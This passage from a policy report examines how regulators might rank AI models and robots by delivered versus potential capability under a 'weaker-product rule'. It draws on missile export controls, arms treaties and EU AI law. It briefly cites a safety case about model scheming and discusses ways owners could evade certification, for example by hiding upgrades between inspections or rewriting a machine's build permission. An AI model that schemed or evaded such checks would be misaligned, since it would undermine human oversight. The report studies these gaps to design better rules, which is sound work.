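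v = 2,000 × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

R = v² / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With a payload of 800 kg, the missile weighs 4,400 kg at launch and 2,000 kg when the fuel is gone. This gives a speed of about 1,577 metres per second and a range of about 253 km.

| Payload | Approximate range | Does this combination reach 500 kg and 300 km? |
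|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 253 km | No, the range is too short |
| 500 kg | 316 km | Yes |
| 300 kg | 372 km | No, the payload is too light |

A missile that can carry 500 kg for 316 km belongs in Category I. A brochure for the same missile could truthfully give either 800 kg over 253 km or 300 kg over 372 km, and neither pair of numbers would put it in that category. An MTCR handbook chapter, *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ significantly from its maker's specifications or its owner's intended use.

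The Annex applies the same approach to range. Officials assume full fuel tanks, no wind and the path that takes a rocket farthest. For a drone they count the one-way distance, so a drone sold for trips of 200 km out and 200 km back has a range of at least 400 km. They also disregard operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link, so a drone with enough fuel for 400 km has a range of 400 km even if its controller loses contact after 100 km.

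A cruise missile's payload includes the warhead, as well as supports and countermeasures that a user could remove without weakening the structure. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the official payload by filling the missile with removable equipment.

The MTCR assumes only very small upgrades. The new owner changes the load and the flight path but doesn't fit a better engine. This is more like choosing the most favourable settings for an AI model than retraining it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied by tens of points depending on the harness and the reasoning setting, and officials who followed the MTCR's approach would have used the highest score, whatever settings the customer planned to use.

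But engineers can calculate the trade-off between payload and range from a few masses and the engine's performance, without firing the missile. Nobody has an equation that gives an AI model's best score from its size and training. The inspector would have to look for the best settings by trial and error, and could miss them. A missile's class also depends on just two quantities, while an AI model can improve in one subject and get worse in another.

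### Repairs, upgrades and parts that someone can copy

The MTCR also separates repairs from improvements. A government that has approved an export may let the same customer have software to fix defects, provided the fix does not otherwise improve the item's performance. If the UR20 robot arm were on the control list, an update like the one that raised its limit from 20 to 25 kg would not meet that condition, and the exporter would have to seek separate approval for it.

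Under another provision, a system that contains a Category I item falls into Category I unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate that item. Suppose a regulator adopted this for the weaker-product rule, and a level-5 machine built a robot with clumsy hands and gave it a copy of its own model. The robot might score below its builder on every physical test, but it would still count as level 5 unless the owner could neither remove nor copy the model, which is difficult to guarantee for software.

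The Annex does not control software that people can buy off the shelf and install without much help, or software that its publisher has released without restrictions on sharing it. The exemption makes sense for export controls, because officials can't stop a file at the border once it is on the internet. But it would leave a serious gap in a rule about AI, because most owners will use upgrades that anyone can download.

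### Warheads a missile carries and warheads it could carry

The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow used both ways of counting. Under START I, signed in 1991, each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads. The American Minuteman III initially counted as three and the submarine-launched Trident II as eight, even if a missile carried fewer. Inspectors could check that no missile carried more than its agreed number.

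A country that wanted a lower warhead count for a type of missile could remove warheads, within limits. If it removed more than two from each missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, because the missile could otherwise have quickly returned to its old load. In the notation for products, this requirement raised K, the cost of returning to the earlier level.

New START, signed in 2010, instead counted the warheads on each deployed missile. The United States later kept 400 Minuteman IIIs deployed with one warhead each, which New START counted as 400 warheads. START I's original figure of three warheads per missile would have given 1,200. Bombers were an exception, since each counted as one warhead although some could carry many more.

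A country could meet New START's limit of 1,550 warheads by taking some off its missiles and storing them, then put them back if relations broke down. Russian officials complained about this "return potential" because the United States had left empty places on many of its missiles. If the treaty had counted the warheads each missile could hold, removing some would not have lowered a country's total, so neither side would have had much reason to do it. Counting loaded warheads gave each side an accurate picture of the forces ready to fire, and inspectors could confirm the count by looking under the cover of a missile they chose.

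Both arguments also apply to machines. Counting only a machine's potential capability gives its builder no credit for delivering a weaker product, while counting only its delivered capability requires inspectors to keep checking it for upgrades. New START relied on repeated checks, which proved fragile. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as the parties had used the only extension it allowed in 2021.

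The comparison with AI is weakest on the work needed to add capability. Putting a warhead back on a missile requires a warhead and a trained crew, and a country with 400 missiles would have to do this 400 times. Inspectors can also count warheads, but they have no comparable way to look inside an AI model and count the abilities that could be added to it.

### What counts as a new AI system in the European Union

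European law puts less weight on predicting changes than on reassessing systems after they change. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires an assessment of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that employers use to choose job applicants, before they go on the market. Once those duties apply, a system will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

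Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Regulators therefore don't have to imagine a typical upgrader in advance, as ATF does.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes don't require a new assessment if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documents, and the first assessment covered them. For example, if a company states that its system will retrain every month on new applications, within limits it has described, the monthly updates don't each require a new assessment. This is a limited form of ranking by potential capability, since the assessors consider the planned changes before the product is delivered. It requires the provider to say what the system will become, which is possible for a regular update but hardly for an agent that rewrites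 its own code in ways nobody chose.

The definition also has a gap for the purposes of the weaker-product rule, because a system can become far more capable without changing its purpose or breaking any of the Act's requirements. If a customer-service system became good enough to design other AI systems but kept answering customers, the gain would not automatically be a substantial modification under the definition.

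### The one-third guideline for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Someone who can't find out the original figure may instead use a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ for those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

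The one-third threshold is the most exact limit on upgrades in any of these laws, but it is the wrong measure for ranking machines because it counts training computation rather than capability. Toolformer, Orca and Minerva each became much better at some tasks after extra training that took 10% of the original computation or less. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could receive up to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ more before reaching the threshold, which is over 200 times the computation used for Toolformer's entire training. New scaffolding requires no training, so it would not count toward the threshold however much it raised a model's score.

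Several small changes could also add up. If four owners in turn each added 10% to the same model's original training, the total would be 40%. Whether anyone had crossed the one-third line would depend on whether officials added the shares together.

The Commission set the threshold to decide who must document a model and answer for it. A generous threshold is sensible for that purpose, because it would be unreasonable to impose those duties on everyone who fine-tunes a chatbot over a weekend. But the threshold isn't evidence that smaller changes leave a model's capability about the same.

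### Machines that change their own behaviour

Robots also come under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers changes made "by physical or digital means", so both new software and a new arm can count. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

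A person who makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must assess the affected machine again. People who modify their own machine for their own use, outside a business, are exempt. A rule against endless building could not safely copy that exemption, because a hobbyist's robot could start a line of machines as well as a company's could.

If a third party's program let a robot arm lift 25 kg instead of 20, whether the modification counted as substantial would depend on the danger it created. In a cage that keeps people out, the heavier load might need no new protection, in which case the modification would not be substantial. If the arm worked next to a person, the same load might need new protection, and the modification could be substantial. The arm would be equally strong in both places, so an inspector couldn't use the Regulation to determine whether it had reached its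 builder's level.

The Regulation has further requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which change how they act as they learn. Before sale, manufacturers must consider the hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. An outside body must also assess safety parts that use machine learning in this way. These rules limit what the machine may do after it learns, and a manufacturer can meet them without knowing how capable it will become. For example, a robot that got better at building robots would still comply if it stayed within its defined task and space.

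### When one upgrade serves every owner

All these laws developed around things that people change one at a time. If a gun kit takes 21 minutes to assemble, a thousand kits take 350 hours, and each buyer has to do some of the work. With software, the work may need to be done only once. Product P would need about $67,000 of work to reach its builder's level. If a thousand owners shared that cost, each would pay $67. If the first owner paid for all of it and published the result, the others would pay only to download it.

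The idea of a typical upgrader doesn't fit AI models well, because one expert can do the work for every user. ATF can test a gun kit on a novice because a novice who buys the kit has to do the work. A novice could not retrain an AI model in 21 minutes, so the same test would put the model in the lower class. But once an expert published new weights, the novice could upgrade the model in less time than it takes to drill a gun frame. Every copy already sold would then move into a higher class, even though no one had changed those copies.

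Guns have begun to raise this difficulty too, because people can now share designs as files. Blackman (2020), a lawyer who represented Defense Distributed, describes how a court blocked the company from posting its files for printing guns. By then people had downloaded the files thousands of times, and they were still easy to find two years later. Anyone who downloaded them still needed a printer, material and patience for each gun, whereas an owner who downloads better weights for a model already has the machine that runs them.

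## Which measure should decide whether a product is weaker?

Laws on guns, missiles and AI systems differ on whether to classify a thing by what it is or by what it could become, so a regulator enforcing the weaker-product rule would have to choose a measure. At least five are available. These five measures, the four test cases and the verdicts on them are original to this report, and the scores are invented.

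### Five ways to rank a product

The simplest measure is capability at delivery, C(m, 0). An inspector can test it on the day of sale without guessing how others will modify the machine later. Anyone who strengthens it afterwards is responsible for that change. But the inspector has to establish what the product includes, which can be unclear. For example, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument did not make clear whether "the model" was only the language model or also its scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails.

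A regulator could keep this measure but require a new certificate after every change. The inspector would still test only what the machine can do now, and the certificate would stay current.

Potential capability, C(m, B), is the best result within a stated upgrade budget. It separates a weak machine that anyone can strengthen in an afternoon from one that a laboratory would need years to strengthen, even if the two score the same at delivery. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in July 2025 for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, takes a similar approach to dangerous abilities. Evaluators must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse a model, and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long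 as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

Self-reach counts only what a product can become without human help. The argument for it is that the rule is meant to stop machines from building endlessly. If every upgrade needs a person, that person can refuse, and the law can hold them responsible.

Finally, a regulator could use the product's ceiling, the highest level it could reach with no limit on money, time or methods. A certificate based on the ceiling would never go out of date. If every product's ceiling were below its builder's level, a line of machines in which each builds the next would have to end, whatever their owners did.

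### Four test cases

A verdict is right if the inspector rejects a product that reaches its builder's original level before building anything, or passes one that stays below that level. The builder scores 70 in the first three cases, and the upgrade budget is $100,000 in every case.

The first product is a kit. It scores zero when it arrives in boxes and 75 once assembled. A buyer can assemble it in an afternoon with $200 of tools.

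The second is a model that a company sells in two versions, one without safeguards that scores 70 and one with safeguards that scores 62. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, gives the unrestricted version only to vetted customers, and never lifts the safeguards for the public. The unrestricted version already equals its builder, so it isn't weaker by any of the five measures. Only the restricted version is useful for comparing them.

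The third is a small model that scores 50 at delivery. With the methods known that day, $100,000 of work would raise its score to 60. A year later, somebody publishes free scaffolding that raises it to 72.

The fourth is a robot arm that misplaces parts by 0.6 mm, while its builder misplaces them by 0.4 mm. Using its camera, the arm learns to correct its errors over a few weeks of practice and becomes as precise as its builder without anyone installing anything.

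| Measure | Kit | Model with safeguards | Small model | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at delivery | Wrongly passes | Right | Wrongly passes | Wrongly passes |
| Delivery, with new certificates | Passes until someone reports the assembly | Right | Passes until someone reports the new software | Passes until someone notices the improvement |
| Potential capability | Right | Right for the public's budget, wrongly rejects for the company's | Wrongly passes | Right |
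| Self-reach | Wrongly passes | Right | Wrongly passes | Right |
| Ceiling | Right | Wrongly rejects | Right | Right |

An inspector who relied on capability at delivery would tend to approve too much, and would miss all three of the products that gain strength after the inspection. Using the ceiling gives the right verdict on those three, but so would rejecting every product. The ceiling would also lead the inspector to reject a small model for which nobody ever wrote better scaffolding.

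Self-reach gives the strangest result. The kit passes because a box of parts can't assemble itself, even though someone could strengthen it in an afternoon for $200. Self-reach is more useful as an extra test, because it can show before delivery that a machine will improve with practice.

Potential capability fails as a measure for the small model because the inspector could count only the methods known at the time. For the model with safeguards, the answer depends on whose budget the inspector uses, since the company can remove the safeguards for almost nothing but the public can't remove them for $100,000. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets. Safeguards can also restrict the use of a model to build another. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed some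 requests about distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to Opus 4.8.

### Shipping a strong product in weak form

If only capability at delivery counted, a seller could get a 75-point machine approved by leaving out a cable, a password or the last day of training, then sending the missing piece to the buyer. Certifying the machine again after each change would prevent this only if somebody noticed the change.

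For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can undermine an earlier approval, including fine-tuning, new firmware, recalibrated sensors, different tools or loads, and new users. It warns that a claim about a deployed robot "can lapse without an obvious failure". It says a minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a new body or a change in core behaviour may need a new evaluation.

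In aviation, whoever wants to keep an approval has the burden of proof. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft. A tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. If only its operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the parts affected by the change need new approval. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for AI documents, but the aviation rule would suit products that can change without anyone noticing. The owner of a changed product would have to show that it was still weaker than its builder, and the product would have no valid certificate until then.

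Inspectors could not keep up with frequent updates unless they approved some in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes along with a medical device. Retraining that follows the plan and meets its test criteria then needs no new application. Under the weaker-product rule, a plan might allow any retraining that kept a product below 60 when its builder had scored 70. Advance approval would help honest owners, but someone trying to evade the rule would not file a plan.

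A checksum reveals almost any alteration to a model's weights, but it doesn't detect new scaffolding, which leaves the weights unchanged. Random inspections help only if the upgrade stays in place long enough. If inspectors come once a year on a random day, and an owner needs ten days to upgrade a machine, use it to build another machine and reverse the upgrade, the inspectors have about a 3% chance of catching the owner.

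Building may be easier to notice than upgrading, because a factory or a large training run is hard to hide. The exception is a program that copies a model to another computer, which is easy to hide. A regulator could require a test immediately before a product builds its first machine, which is when its capability matters.

Even accurate certificates leave a loophole. If the owner of a level-4 product upgrades it to level 5 and reports the change, the new certificate allows the product to build another level-4 machine, so the line can continue forever. To prevent this, the inspector has to compare the upgraded product with its original builder and forbid it to build if it is no longer weaker.

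Copying European law would make that harder. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, the AI Act treats a substantially modified high-risk system as a new system. If a regulator did the same here, the upgraded machine would count as a new product made by its human owner. The weaker-product rule then wouldn't apply, because it doesn't bind human builders.

### Would ranking by potential forbid ordinary computers?

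A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs nobody has written yet. If an inspector ranked an empty laptop by the most it could ever do, it would count as being as strong as the best program that could ever run on it. Only a machine stronger than that program could legally build the laptop, so the rule could bar machines from making most computers.

A budget removes much of the problem, because $100,000 doesn't buy every possible program. But if a free model that runs on a laptop scores 60, every laptop that can run it has a potential capability of at least 60. A machine that scores 55 therefore isn't allowed to build such a laptop, and a machine that scores 70 is allowed to only until free models that run on it reach 70.

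A regulator could instead measure only how much a product saves its owner, compared with reaching the same score without it. Other laptops are cheap, so a new one saves little and could be exempt. This measure makes sense if the regulator worries about who gains access to dangerous abilities. It works less well against endless building, because an owner could install the free model on each new laptop and have it build the next.

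### How long should a certificate last?

A fixed budget buys more as upgrades get cheaper. If the cost falls to a fifth each year, an upgrade that costs $1,000,000 today will cost $200,000 in a year and $40,000 in two. A product certified as weaker at a budget of $100,000 would then lose that status during the second year. The rate is invented, but any steady fall would eventually have the same effect.

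A certificate could therefore expire. Let K be today's cost of raising the product to its builder's level, B the budget and f the factor by which costs fall each year. The cost reaches the budget after log(K/B) / log(f) years. With a budget of $100,000, this gives:

| Cost of catching up today | Costs fall to a fifth each year | Costs fall to a twentieth each year |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5 months | 3 months |
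| $1,000,000 | 17 months | 9 months |
| $10,000,000 | 34 months | 18 months |

These are the latest dates a regulator could safely choose. Someone may already know of a cheaper upgrade than any the inspector knows, and new methods can appear suddenly, as the small model's scaffolding did. So a certificate also needs a list of events that end it early.

AI companies already face or set themselves similar deadlines. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so it reviews older models along with new ones. The European Commission's Chapter requires a provider to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

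The six-month deadline doesn't apply to models whose capabilities haven't changed, which could exempt the small model in the third case even while someone else was writing its scaffolding. The provider would still have to update its report if it had reasonable grounds to believe that outside developments had seriously undermined the assessment, but that again depends on someone noticing those developments.

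*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state and justify how long a safety argument remains valid. It points out that some of the abilities that would undermine Google DeepMind's argument also make a model more useful, so the company will be working to add them. It also calls for the argument itself to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A certificate of weakness could likewise name, for example, a score that would end the certificate as soon as anyone reached that score with the product.

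### Has anyone got the best out of a current model?

One argument against any estimate of potential capability is that nobody has fully elicited a leading AI model for years. On this view, the last models to be fully elicited were probably the BERT family, language models that began in 2018, and before them ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015. Thousands of researchers spent years finding out what those models could do. Developers now replace their main models within months, so it is rarely worth continuing to improve an old one. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years.

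The argument includes a challenge: could a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computation used in a leading model's original training, get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks? Most people who worry about AI risk would probably say no, but nobody has a way to prove it. One reply is that past trends and indirect evidence can still narrow the range of plausible answers, even if they can't rule the possibility out.

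The challenge is most damaging to the ceiling, because four years of work by one team is far less than unlimited effort. It matters less for a small budget. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so a tenth of the computation would cost $5 million before salaries. An inspector with a budget of $100,000 therefore doesn't have to answer the challenge, but can't ignore it, because thousands of people with small budgets may find what one well-funded team would miss. If governments stopped companies from training new models, researchers would probably return to the old ones, and certificates for those models could go out of date faster.

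Much AI regulation assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training, so developers can test a model and add safeguards before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that this approach works less well as more of the gains in ability come from sources other than training. They want developers to ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?", which is very close to asking for C(m, B).

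They accept that developers may still not foresee everything later users can do. They therefore recommend watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, and retesting released models when new techniques appear. They also recommend forecasting, which they expect to work better for gains from extra computation than for gains from new tools and scaffolding. Monitoring would be more likely than forecasting to catch the free scaffolding in the small model's case.

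Goemans and colleagues would also give some responsibility to companies that build much stronger systems on other companies' models. Under the weaker-product rule, whoever published the scaffolding might then have to report that it raised the small model from 50 to 72. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to find the few important systems among a very large number. Critics may object that adding more kinds of regulation now would stretch resources and turn some of the regulation into box-ticking. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments will be unprepared if they wait until regulating models alone has clearly failed. This is a reasonable case for preparing, but they offer no evidence that the additional measures would work.

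### Should the builder be ranked by its potential too?

An owner might argue that if the inspector counts a product's possible upgrades, the inspector should, in fairness, count the builder's too. Suppose a builder scores 70 when it builds the product and could reach 90 with $100,000 of upgrades. The product scores 80 at delivery and could reach 95 with the same budget.

| Builder's score | Product's score | Result |
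|---|---|---|
| Potential, 90 | At delivery, 80 | Passes |
| When it built the product, 70 | At delivery, 80 | Fails |
| Potential, 90 | Potential, 95 | Fails |
| When it built the product, 70 | Potential, 95 | Fails |

The product passes only the first comparison, although it is stronger than its builder both before and after upgrades. A regulator who gave builders credit for upgrades they never received would approve many products like this. Comparing the product's potential with its builder's potential is safer but still fails for product R, which could overtake its builder's original score. The comparison in the last row is the strictest, and it prevents both mistakes if the budget covers every later upgrade.

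The builder's level should also be the one it had when it started work. Otherwise an owner could let a 70-point machine build an 80-point one, then upgrade the builder to 85 before the inspection so that the product counts as weaker. For an AI model, the owner could save a copy of the weights, software and settings used on the day work started. A robot wears out and gets new parts, so the inspector would need measurements made at the time.

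Anthropic similarly uses a fixed period in one of its thresholds, which applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If the company used the latest pace instead, the threshold would become harder to reach whenever progress sped up.

The European Commission's Chapter has the closest published equivalent to a comparison between builder and product. A provider can skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is similar to or safer than a "safe reference model". On the same kinds of test of general and dangerous abilities, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors.

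If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. The weaker-product rule would need a similar provision. If inspectors discovered that a builder had scored 70 by cheating and could score only 58 without it, they would have to withdraw the certificates of any products that scored from 58 to 69.

A regulator could also permanently fix each machine's permission to build at the level on its first certificate. A machine certified at level 4 could then build only machines of level 3 or lower, even after an upgrade to level 5. A line that started at level 5 would end after at most five generations, however many upgrades the owners made. Like Ellery's counter, this rule would limit only the ability to build. The limit would also have to remain in place after an upgrade, but an owner who can rewrite a machine's software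 may be able to rewrite its permission too.
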